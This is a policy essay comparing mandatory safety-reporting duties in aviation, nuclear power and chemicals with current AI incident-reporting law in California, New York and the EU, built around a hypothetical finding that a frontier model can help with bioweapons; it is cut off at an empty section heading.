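Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines in a new position, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, it added flight-control software called MCAS, which could move the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any action by the pilots. During certification, Boeing increased MCAS's maximum movement of the stabilizer from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees. It also extended MCAS from high altitudes to relatively low altitudes and speeds, where pilots have less room to recover. According to the FAA, investigations generally found that Boeing had not adequately disclosed these changes to the agency. They also found that Boeing's safety assessments considered a single MCAS activation but not repeated ones. The FAA approved the plane in 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March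 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. The investigations found that bad data from a single sensor could make MCAS force the nose down repeatedly.

The rule on defects wasn't designed to catch this, because it applies to products a company has already shipped. The FAA needed an accurate description of the design while deciding whether to approve it.

### What applicants must disclose now

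The U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* became law in December 2020. Its disclosure duties are now in the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. A company that applies for or holds a type certificate for a large airplane must give the FAA five kinds of "safety critical information":

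- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can operate a function needed to control the plane, or change the plane's path or speed, without a command from the crew
- the same details for the autopilot and the automatic throttle
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software didn't correct it
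- a safety assessment of the automatic systems above, and of any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

MCAS would have fallen under the first and fourth items. The company must also disclose new information, or a change to the design or analysis, that would materially alter what it has submitted. An increase from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees would surely count. Flight manuals must describe automatic systems like MCAS and explain what the crew should do if those systems fail.

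A "catastrophic" failure is one that could cause the loss of the airplane, and FAA standards require that it occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If 1,000 planes of one model each flew 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once in 333 years. A company therefore has to report a conclusion about an accident it expects never to happen.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a manufacturer of Boeing's size. But the FAA can also refuse or revoke an aircraft's type certificate, and an airliner can't carry paying passengers without one. That power gives a company a much stronger reason to answer the agency's questions. An employee who holds an airline pilot's certificate and knowingly lies about these subjects on the company's behalf loses the certificate.

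The law leaves the form and timing of disclosure to the FAA, which has been slow to settle them. In January 2024 it proposed that applicants submit the information within a year of applying or six months before they want approval, whichever is earlier. They would then have three business days to report any material change. Companies with existing certificates would have 90 days to disclose anything they knew and hadn't already submitted.

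The FAA does not appear to have finalized this proposal by mid-September 2026, and in the meantime it relies on guidance. Its 2023 notice *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* asked applicants to report a design change once they were more likely than not to adopt it, but acknowledged that the notice didn't have the force of law. The FAA issued another notice on the subject in March 2026.

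### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA lets many manufacturers check parts of their own designs on its behalf. Almost every American company with a type certificate for a large airplane has this authority, so a Boeing engineer's safety assessment may go to another Boeing employee rather than to a government official. This is practical because company staff know the design and the FAA would need many more engineers to replace them. But if those staff find a problem, they have to tell their own employer that its new airplane isn't ready. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation processes had hindered its oversight of the plane.

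Congress restricted this practice without ending it. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must review and validate a company's assumptions about human factors, such as how quickly pilots will react to a failure, before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. The 2024 proposal would also require companies to send safety-critical information to the FAA itself, not just to company employees acting on the FAA's behalf.

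Companies that act for the FAA must report more than other manufacturers. They must tell the agency, without being asked, about any condition that could lead it to find a product unsafe, even if the condition isn't on the list of 13 occurrences. The FAA says that list hasn't changed in substance for half a century.

### Does all this reporting make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from reporting. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry that analyzes safety data, says the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. That figure compares the risk before and after the team began its work, but airlines also bought better aircraft and followed new regulations in those years.

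As evidence that ASRS works, NASA mainly cites changes that ASRS reports helped bring about. These include the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight, and training that teaches crews to work together and speak up about mistakes. These examples show that the reports were useful, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. In 2025 reports to the charter operators' program declined, and the Air Charter Safety Foundation called this an encouraging sign that safety measures were working. But earlier that year the foundation had warned that employees might be taking part less. AIN thought this could be the likelier explanation, since ASRS reports remained high. ASRS has a similar limitation. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that people choose what to report and that NASA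 doesn't verify it. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

Accurate information helps only if someone acts on it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched existing records for October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA had kept the helicopter route open throughout that period.

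## What must nuclear operators and chemical makers report?

Like airlines, American nuclear plants must report many dangerous conditions even if nobody gets hurt. They must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them, within one, four or eight hours, depending on the problem. In many cases they must also send a detailed written report within 60 days. Companies that supply safety equipment must report defects in it, and the NRC stations inspectors at the plants. In September 2026 the NRC proposed changes to several of these rules, but the existing ones appear to be still in force as of early December.

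### Telephone reports

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Plants therefore have backup pumps, valves and generators that may sit idle for months and then have to work immediately. Many reporting rules are about whether that equipment would have worked if it had been needed.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the deadlines for telephone reports under *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The "operating limits" in the table are the plant's technical specifications, the conditions it must meet to run under its license.

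| Event | Call due within |
|---|---|
| The company declares an emergency | 1 hour of the declaration, and immediately after it tells state or local agencies |
| Operators deliberately depart from the operating limits in an emergency, as the rules allow | 1 hour |
| The plant begins a shutdown that its operating limits require | 4 hours |
| The system that shuts down the reactor activates unexpectedly while the reactor is running | 4 hours |
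| Emergency cooling water flows into the reactor's cooling system, or should have | 4 hours |
| The company plans a news release, or tells another government agency, about a safety or environmental matter | 4 hours |
| The plant or one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded | 8 hours |
| Someone discovers a condition that could have stopped a vital safety system from doing its job | 8 hours |
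| A person contaminated with radioactive material has to go to an outside medical facility for treatment | 8 hours |
| The plant loses a large part of its control-room information or emergency communications | 8 hours |

Only the item about medical treatment depends on what happened to a person. In the item about cooling water, the words "or should have" cover a case in which the plant needed emergency cooling but the system failed to start, which the plant might not otherwise have to report.

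The item about vital safety systems covers the most near misses. It applies to systems that shut down the reactor, remove its remaining heat, control radioactive releases or limit the consequences of an accident. The problem can be a broken part, a bad procedure or a mistake in the original design. If an engineer rereads an old calculation and realizes that the cooling pumps are too weak, the plant has eight hours to call, even if nobody has ever needed the pumps.

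This item doesn't require a call about a single broken component if other equipment in the same system could have done its work, such as a second identical pump that is ready to run. That seems sensible, since a large plant has thousands of parts and the NRC would learn little from a call about every worn bearing, but losing one of two pumps still leaves the system closer to failure.

The one-hour limit for reporting an emergency starts when the company declares it, so a company that hesitates to declare one also delays the call. The four-hour and eight-hour limits partly protect against this because they generally run from the event itself. Even if managers spent all night debating whether to declare an emergency, the plant could still have to call the NRC about the equipment that had failed.

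For an alert or either of the two more serious classes of emergency, the company must also switch on a data link within an hour of the declaration. The link sends readings from the plant's computers to the NRC, so officials don't have to rely entirely on telephone reports.

After its first call, while the event continues, the plant must immediately report any worsening of its condition, the results of its own assessments and whether its protective measures are working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so a company that can't explain what its reactor is doing must tell the NRC so without waiting until it can. If the NRC asks, the plant must keep the line open.

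The duty to call covers only events from the three years before their discovery. If engineers found out in 2027 that a backup generator had been useless for a week in 2022, they wouldn't have to call.

### Written reports

The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* gives a plant 60 days from discovering an event to send the NRC a written account. Many events require both a call and a written report. Some require only the written report, including:

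- running the plant in a condition that its operating limits prohibit
- a single cause that disables equipment in two or more independent backups
- a radioactive release that averages more than 20 times the applicable concentration limit over an hour
- a fire, a toxic gas release, a natural event or another hazard that actually threatens the plant's safety

The item about a single cause addresses a weakness in the exception for broken parts. Backups protect a plant only if they are unlikely to fail together. If a technician puts the wrong grease in one cooling pump and one emergency generator and both stop working, the plant can still cool its reactor with the spare pump and generator. It must report the event anyway, because the same mistake could easily have disabled the spares too.

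The written rule also covers past problems that the telephone rule does not. If a plant discovers a problem that could have made a safety system fail, it has to call only if the problem still exists at that point. For example, if engineers learn in June that two pumps would have failed during one week in January, and the pumps have since been repaired, the plant doesn't have to call but must still submit a written report. A fault that no longer exists is less urgent, but the report is still useful because other plants may have the same fault.

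Some minor events are exempt. For example, a plant that forgot a scheduled valve test doesn't have to report the lapse if it later did the test and found that the valve worked.

A report must be clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants in general, but not this one, to follow the whole event. The plant has to describe:

- what condition it was in beforehand, and which equipment was already out of service
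- what happened, with dates and approximate times
- how each part failed and why, if known
- how someone discovered each failure
- any human error that was a root cause, and the circumstances that led to it
- the manufacturer and model number of each part that failed
- what other equipment could have done the same job
- what the company will do to make a repeat less likely
- similar events at the same plant in the past

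This is much more than the short statement California accepts from an AI developer. The model number lets an engineer at another plant check whether that plant uses the same part. The description of other available equipment helps officials judge how close the plant came to an accident. The list of earlier events can reveal that a company has repaired the same valve three times without solving the problem. The report must also give the name and telephone number of someone at the company who knows about the event.

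Because the report must give the cause only "if known," a company that hasn't found the cause after 60 days can say so and still meet the deadline. The NRC can demand more information in writing, but only if it needs it to understand an unusually complex or significant event.

### Defects in equipment

A supplier may learn that a part is faulty before the plant's operator does, from its own records or another customer's complaint. A 1974 law therefore also requires suppliers and builders to report defects, and it makes individual directors and senior officers responsible for doing so. The NRC's rules under that law, known as Part 21, date from 1977 and are in the eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*.

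The law requires a director or responsible officer to notify the NRC on receiving information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a violation of NRC requirements that relates to such a hazard. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of the public. The duty applies even if the part hasn't failed and there is no proof that it will.

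The process starts when something a company delivered doesn't match the technical requirements in the order, which the rules call a deviation. For example, a valve's steel might be thinner than the customer specified. The company then evaluates whether the thin steel could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the valve has a defect and the company must report it. Otherwise, the company has nothing to report.

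The rules cover services as well as hardware. Safety-related design, analysis, testing and consulting count as part of the equipment they are for, so a consulting firm that finds a mistake in its strength calculation for a valve may have to report it.

The NRC's Part 21 reporting rules don't cover the makers of ordinary commercial parts. If a factory sells the same bolts to nuclear plants and farm-equipment makers, the duty to report falls on whoever checks the bolts and approves them for a nuclear safety system, which might be the plant itself or a specialist company. This keeps ordinary manufacturers in the market, but the rules don't require a bolt factory that finds a bad batch to tell the NRC.

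The company has 60 days from discovery to finish its evaluation. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report that describes the deviation and gives a completion date. The NRC should therefore hear about a potentially serious problem within about two months, even if the company's engineers still disagree about it. An aircraft maker's 24 hours, by contrast, start only once it has determined that it has something to report.

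However, "discovery" here means the completion of the first document that identifies the deviation. If an engineer notices the thin steel in March but nobody finishes that document until May, the 60 days start in May. A company that is slow to write things down therefore gets more time.

The company must give the NRC a first notice by fax or telephone within two days after a director or responsible officer receives the information, according to the eCFR. The notice isn't necessary if that person actually knows that someone has already told the NRC about the defect in writing.

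As an example of how the rules fit together, suppose that early on March 1, 2027, both backup cooling pumps at a running plant seize up during a test because their bearings are too soft.

- **2 a.m., March 1:** Technicians discover that neither pump works. The plant has until 10 a.m. to call the NRC.
- **5 a.m.:** The operating limits force the plant to begin shutting down. It must call about the shutdown by 9 a.m., and would probably cover both problems in one call.
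- **March 8:** The pump maker completes a document showing that the bearings don't match the order. It has until May 7 to evaluate them or send an interim report.
- **April 30:** The plant's written report is due, including the pumps' model number.
- **May 10:** If a director of the pump maker receives the finding that day, the NRC must hear from the company by May 12, unless the director knows that the plant's report has already described the defect.

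The plant doesn't have to file a separate Part 21 report, because its reports under the other two rules satisfy that duty.

The rules also let workers report defects that their employer is reluctant to report. A company must conspicuously display Part 21, the law behind it and the company's own reporting procedures, so an inspector in a pump factory can learn that directors have a personal duty to report. Anyone may tell the NRC about a suspected defect, including by collect call, and the agency withholds the person's identity as far as the law allows.

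Directors and officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC can face civil penalties, according to the NRC's *3150-0035 Reporting of Defects + Noncompliance Revised Supporting Statement*. The word "knowingly" significantly limits this liability, since a director who never received the engineers' findings may have a good defense. Even so, a penalty on individuals is harder for a company to treat as a routine cost than a fine on the company alone.

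In the same document, the NRC estimated that about 2,000 organizations were subject to Part 21, but it expected only 355 of them to file a report or keep records during the period the estimate covered. Many of the others may have supplied few parts or found nothing wrong with them, so the difference doesn't prove that they were hiding defects.

### Complete and accurate information

All these reports depend on what the company chooses to put in them. The NRC's 1987 rule *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires any information that a license holder or applicant gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

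The rule has no exception for good faith, so it covers honest mistakes as well as lies. For example, it would cover a plant's report that it tested both emergency generators in March if a clerk had misread the log and only one was tested. The NRC would presumably treat a clerk's slip more leniently than a cover-up. The FAA dropped its plan for a similar ban in aviation.

The word "complete" makes the rule even stricter. If the plant did test both generators but one started only on the fourth attempt, a report that both "started during testing" would be true but probably violate the rule.

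The same standard applies to records that the law requires a company to keep, even if it never sends them to the NRC. This matters because inspectors and the engineers who write event reports rely on those records. A technician who signs for an inspection that never took place could put the company in violation that day, even if no accident has led anyone to check the log.

A second part of the rule covers information that no other reporting rule does. If a company identifies such information about its licensed activity as having a significant implication for public health and safety, it must tell the NRC within two working days. Suppose a geologist hired by a plant finds evidence that the river beside it once flooded far higher than the plant's designers assumed. Once the company recognizes that the finding is significant for safety, it must report it, even though nothing has broken and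 the river is calm.

The word "identifies" weakens this part of the rule, because a company violates it only if the company itself has identified the information as significant. If nobody reads the geologist's report, or managers sincerely decide that the evidence is too uncertain to matter, the company hasn't violated this part. An investigator would need something like an email or meeting minutes to show that the company had recognized the information as significant. The rule could also encourage managers to avoid putting such a conclusion in writing. The requirement works best alongside the lists of specific events, which apply whether or not the company thinks an event is important.

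### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC gets information from resident inspectors as well as from reports. These inspectors are NRC employees who work full-time at nuclear sites. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company must provide them with office space, with a suggested size of 250 square feet. The NRC must approve the room and supplies the furniture. Larger sites may have to make space for additional inspectors.

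The company must also give resident inspectors immediate access to the site. An inspector who reads that a pump is back in service can walk over and look at it, or ask the mechanic who repaired it. This makes it riskier to file a false report and helps the NRC notice problems the company hasn't recognized.

But a few resident inspectors can't watch an entire plant or see inside every pipe, and they would have little chance of noticing a mistake in calculations made by a supplier hundreds of miles away. They may also come to trust the people they work beside every day. Inspectors provide a check on the company's reports, but they would struggle to replace those reports.

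### The rules under revision

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate notices for events that aren't emergencies. The change would eliminate the four-hour and eight-hour telephone reports and leave mainly those for declared emergencies. In *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the NRC agreed to consider the issues the petition raised.

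There is a reasonable case for the change, since plants have to describe many of these events in writing anyway and a resident inspector may already know about them. A call about a problem that the operators have fixed might not lead to any action. But 60 days is a long time to wait if another plant has the same bad bearings, and an official who hears from three plants in one week might notice a pattern that an inspector at a single site could not see.

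The issue returned in 2026 as part of a much larger rewrite of the NRC's rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directs the agency to modernize its rules and license reactors faster. gHale's trade press article *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) lists the main changes the agency proposed in September, which include updating the requirements for reporting nonemergency events, clarifying and updating the rules on defects, and reducing routine reporting and recordkeeping. NRC chairman Ho K. Nieh described the result as a framework that "maintains strong safety margins" while removing unnecessary constraints.

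"Update" could mean anything from clarifying the wording to ending most telephone calls. Which requirements the NRC removes matters more than how many pages it cuts. Dropping duplicate paperwork would do the public little harm, but dropping the call about safety systems that could have failed would remove one of the NRC's quickest ways to learn of a near miss.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on September 24, with comments due by November 9, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the expected date of the final version. In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that the NRC had finalized its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order. The change lets license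 applicants use test data from Energy Department and War Department reactor programs, and it doesn't concern event reports.

Newer reactors will still have reporting duties if they use a different kind of license. In March 2026 the NRC finalized Part 53, an additional set of licensing rules for commercial plants. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* covers plants licensed under Part 53, and the eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* applies the same standard to the information they give the agency. The NRC also extended its rules on defects to these plants.

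One provision of Part 21 will lapse on January 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it. It says that the only staff interpretations of Part 21 that bind the agency are written ones by the NRC's general counsel, unless the commission authorizes others in writing. The duty to report defects doesn't depend on this provision.

Some in Congress question whether the NRC has adequately studied how so many changes will together affect safety and independent oversight. Their September 18 letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), counts 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, plus 71 guidance documents. It also cites revisions to the Reactor Oversight Process, through which the agency inspects and rates operating plants. The letter supports more efficient regulation but asks the NRC to list every requirement it has changed or removed, justify each important change, and hand over formal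 objections from its own staff.

The letter mainly concerns a separate proposal on radiation protection, which the NRC published in July. That proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. It would also revise the rules on monitoring and reporting. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expects the final version in February 2027, about six weeks before the changes to event and defect reporting.

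## Which safety findings can an AI developer still keep to itself?

An AI developer can lawfully keep a dangerous test result to itself for months if nobody gets hurt and no official asks about it. The same is true of most near misses and failed safeguards. Aircraft makers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies must report many comparable discoveries within hours or weeks. Experts still disagree about how to measure what an AI model can do, which justifies some of this difference but doesn't explain why American law lets a developer delete its test records or leave so much out of its reports.

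### One finding under each law

Suppose that on April 5, 2027, a large frontier developer finishes a trial in which beginners use its new model to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. Outside virologists hired to grade the trial conclude that the model gives expert-level help toward a biological weapon. Only the company's engineers can use the model, and nobody has been harmed.

The company works in San Francisco and New York and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It sent its last quarterly risk summaries to the two states on March 31, and it will release the model on October 4. The table compares its deadlines with those for similar discoveries in older industries.

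| Discovery on April 5 | Who must hear | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI model can help make a bioweapon | Cal OES and DIGIT, in a summary of internal-use risk | June 30, if the company has assessed the risk by then |
| Same | AI Office, in the model report | October 4, or October 25 if the AI Office accepts a delay |
| Same | CAISI and UK AISI, under their testing agreements | No legal deadline |
| A nuclear plant's backup cooling pumps are too weak | NRC | April 5, within 8 hours |
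| Engine parts already in use have dangerous cracks | FAA | 24 hours after the manufacturer determines that it must report |
| A chemical causes birth defects in laboratory animals | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | May 5 |

The states might not learn much on June 30. The summaries cover assessments of the risk from internal use, so if the company is still working out what the trial means for its own engineers, it can hold the result until September 30. California also lets the company choose a longer schedule. The company would have to act sooner if it had promised in its published safety framework to tell a government when a model reached this level, because both states penalize large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

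The AI Office may have a company's forecast of a riskier model before it learns that the model exists. Under the Code's safety chapter, as republished by the Future of Life Institute, a company must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model's compute. In the framework, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office could therefore know that the company expected such a model in 2027 without learning in April that it had one.

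The company might have to tell the EU about the finding sooner because of its older models. If the trial used a better method than earlier tests and gave the company good reason to think a model already on sale was more dangerous than it had reported, the company would have to update that model's report.

The company has no legal duty to share its own results with the government testers, and CAISI's unpublished agreements may not require this either. Competitors might learn of a finding before the government does, because the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern" with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how companies carry out that agreement.

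### What a chemical company would owe

The closest older rule is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a 1976 American law. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. It is exempt only if it knows the EPA has already been adequately informed. In its guidance, the EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days, or within 24 hours for emergencies such as a dangerous spill.

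Information alone can trigger this duty, so an animal study can be enough even if no person has fallen ill. The company considers how serious the effect is and how likely people are to be exposed. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to decide whether its virus trial reasonably supported the conclusion that the model was dangerous. The trial probably would support that conclusion, though the developer could argue that the risk was small because access to the model was tightly restricted.

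A duty this broad still depends on someone in the company obeying it. In 1981 DuPont learned that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA got the evidence 20 years later from a lawyer for people who lived near a DuPont plant. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle this and other claims, without admitting that it had broken the law.

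The aviation and nuclear rules fit the virus trial less well because they mostly concern equipment failures. The closest are probably the duties to tell the FAA about expected hazards in a new airliner and to tell the NRC, within two working days, about information that a nuclear plant's operator recognizes as significant for public safety.

### The regimes side by side

The EU column includes the Code's commitments, which apply only to companies that signed it.

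| | EU | California and New York | Aviation | Nuclear | Chemicals (TSCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before harm | Model report around release | Summaries of risk | Defects, and hazards in new airliners | Defects and unsafe conditions | Evidence of substantial risk |
| Near misses | Through updates to model reports | Only some deception of the developer | Listed kinds | Listed kinds | Only if they reveal a substantial risk |
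| Internal use | Disputed | Quarterly summaries | Test flights need FAA permission | Covered | Covered, including research chemicals |
| Completeness | Fines for incomplete answers | Ban on misleading statements | Ban on knowing omissions | All material information complete and accurate | Notice must summarize the evidence |
| Preservation of records | 5 years for incidents, 10 for model documents | 5 years for the full text of redacted publications | Until the NTSB releases them | 5 years for evaluations of possible defects | 30 years for alleged harm to workers' health |
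| Independent investigation | AI Office may evaluate a model | None required | NTSB | NRC inspectors | EPA can inspect and subpoena |
| Protection for those who report | Whistleblower law, no safe harbor for companies | Some employees in California, none in New York's act | Individuals and companies | Workers | Workers, and lower penalties for companies that disclose violations |
| Largest penalties | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million for hiding critical design information, and loss of certificate | Over $300,000 a day, and loss of license | About $50,000 a day |
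| Lessons shared | No duty to tell other developers | Anonymized annual report | NASA alerts and public database | NRC publishes event reports | EPA publishes notices |

California's legislators seem to have wanted to hear about findings like the virus trial. The act's opening section, reproduced by AGORA, says that incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The New York State Senate's bill uses similar words. But neither state's definition of a critical safety incident includes a new capability.

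Near misses are valuable partly because they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it is similar to the hospital's, a law that requires reports only after an injury will not cover most of the incidents that developers could learn from.

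Internal use is a bigger gap in AI than in the older industries because a developer can use a finished model for months without anyone's permission. An aircraft maker needs some form of FAA approval even for test flights, and the NRC regulates the everyday running of a reactor. California's quarterly summaries are a useful substitute, but according to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal use from what companies had to publish and left only the confidential summaries.

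A developer also has more freedom to leave things out. Suppose the June summary calls the risk from internal use low and omits the virus trial. Under the NRC's standard for completeness, the omission would probably be a violation even if it was an honest mistake. California, however, would have to show that the summary was misleading, and the company could argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith. Wei and Heim report that when federal requirements didn't make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave investigators confusing answers. One later recalled cars for the same problems that investigators had identified.

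The Code of Practice warns that evidence can be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident. Signatories therefore keep track of relevant information in advance, along with their important decisions about risk. They must keep descriptions of their tests and the results for at least 10 years after they put a model on the market, though it is unclear how this applies to a model that is never put on the market. SB 53 has no rule about test records, so the company could delete the transcripts of the virus trial the next day unless its framework, a lawsuit or another law required it to keep them.

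Deleted transcripts would matter less if someone other than the developer investigated. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. The EU's AI Office can do more because it can demand the transcripts and test the model, but GovAI notes that EU law doesn't require an independent outside investigation after an incident.

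California gives some whistleblowers strong protection. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while her case continues, and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, so the outside virologists who graded the trial would have to look for it elsewhere. California, New York and the EU offer no safe harbor to companies that report themselves, which may make companies less candid. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court.

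Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Fines under the older American regimes are small too. DuPont's penalty, for example, was about 0.04% of its annual revenue. But the FAA and the NRC can also stop a company from operating, which is a much greater threat than a fine.

Other developers may never hear what the company learned. A nuclear engineer can read about a failed pump at another plant, and a pilot can search NASA's database for mistakes at an unfamiliar airport. No equivalent public system lets AI developers learn from confidential reports. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that managing these risks requires getting timely, usable information to the right people. The Forum's information-sharing agreement could help with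 that, but only among its members.

### Where AI law does more

AI law is stronger than the older rules in several respects. A large frontier developer in California must publish its safety framework and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, whereas aircraft makers generally give their detailed safety assessments to the FAA, not to the public. Publication at least lets people notice when an AI company appears to break a promise, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

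The quarterly summaries are due even when nothing has gone wrong, while the defect rules in the other industries apply only once a company has found a problem. Officials can therefore learn from a summary that a company is giving a model more freedom inside its network, even if every engineer thinks this is safe. Cal OES can also notice a missing summary more easily because it knows when to expect one.

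The EU's model report goes further because it gives officials enough detail to question the company's reasoning as well as its conclusions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely. CSET was assessing the chapter's requirements, and there is little public evidence yet of how well companies follow them.

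### Is the comparison fair?

Frontier AI could plausibly cause harm on the same scale as nuclear power or aviation. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes all three, along with some dangerous biological research, as "security-critical", meaning that they pose extreme risks to national security. But the reporting rules used in those older industries may not work for AI, even if the stakes are similar.

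Aviation and nuclear power are also stricter than many industries. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature on reporting systems in nine American fields where such systems are well established: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. California's focus on death and injury is therefore less unusual than a comparison with nuclear plants suggests.

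California's reporting mandate is narrow, and the state has no developed voluntary system for reporting AI near misses to make up for that. Wei and Heim think mandatory reports alone may not be enough for an industry to learn from its mistakes, because severe accidents are rare and much of the useful information comes from smaller problems. Their cases are American, and they didn't weigh the costs and benefits of AI incident reporting, so their study is better evidence about how to design a reporting system than about whether AI needs one.

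Airliners need the FAA's approval and reactors need a license, and the government can withdraw either. That gives companies a strong reason to answer regulators' questions. The approval process also gives officials a detailed description of the design before anything goes wrong. AI developers need no such license, although the European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model gives it some of the same leverage.

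AI law has nothing quite like the disclosures Boeing must make before the FAA approves an airliner, because AI developers don't need a license. But that doesn't explain why they have no duty to report known dangers. Chemical companies have had that duty for half a century, and many of the chemicals it covers need no license. Nor does it explain the lack of independent investigators, since the NTSB doesn't license anyone. If anything, the absence of a license makes California's small penalties harder to defend, because a regulator that can't shut a company down needs larger fines.

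There is no agreed list of AI defects. A cooling pump has failed if it moves less water than its specification requires, but a model that helps a beginner make a virus may be working as its designers intended, only for the wrong person. A law that required a report whenever a model did something undesirable would flood officials with trivial cases. Wei and Heim warn about this but also find that vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting. They consider it unclear which kind of definition would suit AI.

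That is a good reason to be cautious about a general duty to report AI defects or near misses, but a weaker one for keeping the virus trial secret. California already requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, so the company has already defined which results matter. A reporting duty could use those thresholds, though companies might then set them higher.

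Precise definitions can also leave gaps in reporting rules. Some state laws once exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, which a thief can't read without the key. But Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies also failed to report thefts in which the key was stolen along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. SB 53's rule on stolen weights has a similar gap, since it doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a dangerous model until someone gets hurt.

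Two competent engineers testing the same pump should get nearly the same result, but two AI laboratories running the virus trial might disagree because they chose different beginners or gave them different amounts of time with the model. A failed test may also mean only that the testers didn't know how to get the best out of the model. This is a good reason not to punish honest mistakes as strictly as the NRC's rule allows, and not to demand a firm conclusion within eight hours.

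But uncertainty about a result doesn't justify withholding it. A nuclear supplier that can't finish evaluating a possible defect within 60 days must send the NRC an interim report. A developer could likewise describe the trial, give the scores and explain why its experts disagree. Uncertainty doesn't justify deleting the records either, because other experts may need them to settle the disagreement.

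Aviation's success with voluntary, confidential reporting may be hard to repeat in AI. The Federal Railroad Administration copied NASA's system, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think competition could make AI companies similarly reluctant. The AI industry also has almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's reporting programs. Close cooperation between developers and officials could also leave regulators too friendly to the companies they oversee.

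Security is a good reason to keep the details of the virus trial from the public, and perhaps from most competitors, but not from a government office that can store them securely. The EPA, the FAA and the NRC all receive information that companies would rather not publish.

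## Would the proposed reforms close the gaps?

The proposed reforms would close many of the gaps, but none had become law by December 6, 2026. Several would make developers report escapes and near misses before anyone gets hurt, and others would put outside evaluators in the laboratories. Dangerous test results are harder to deal with, because a company that must report whatever its tests find has a reason to run fewer tests.

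### Where the proposals stand

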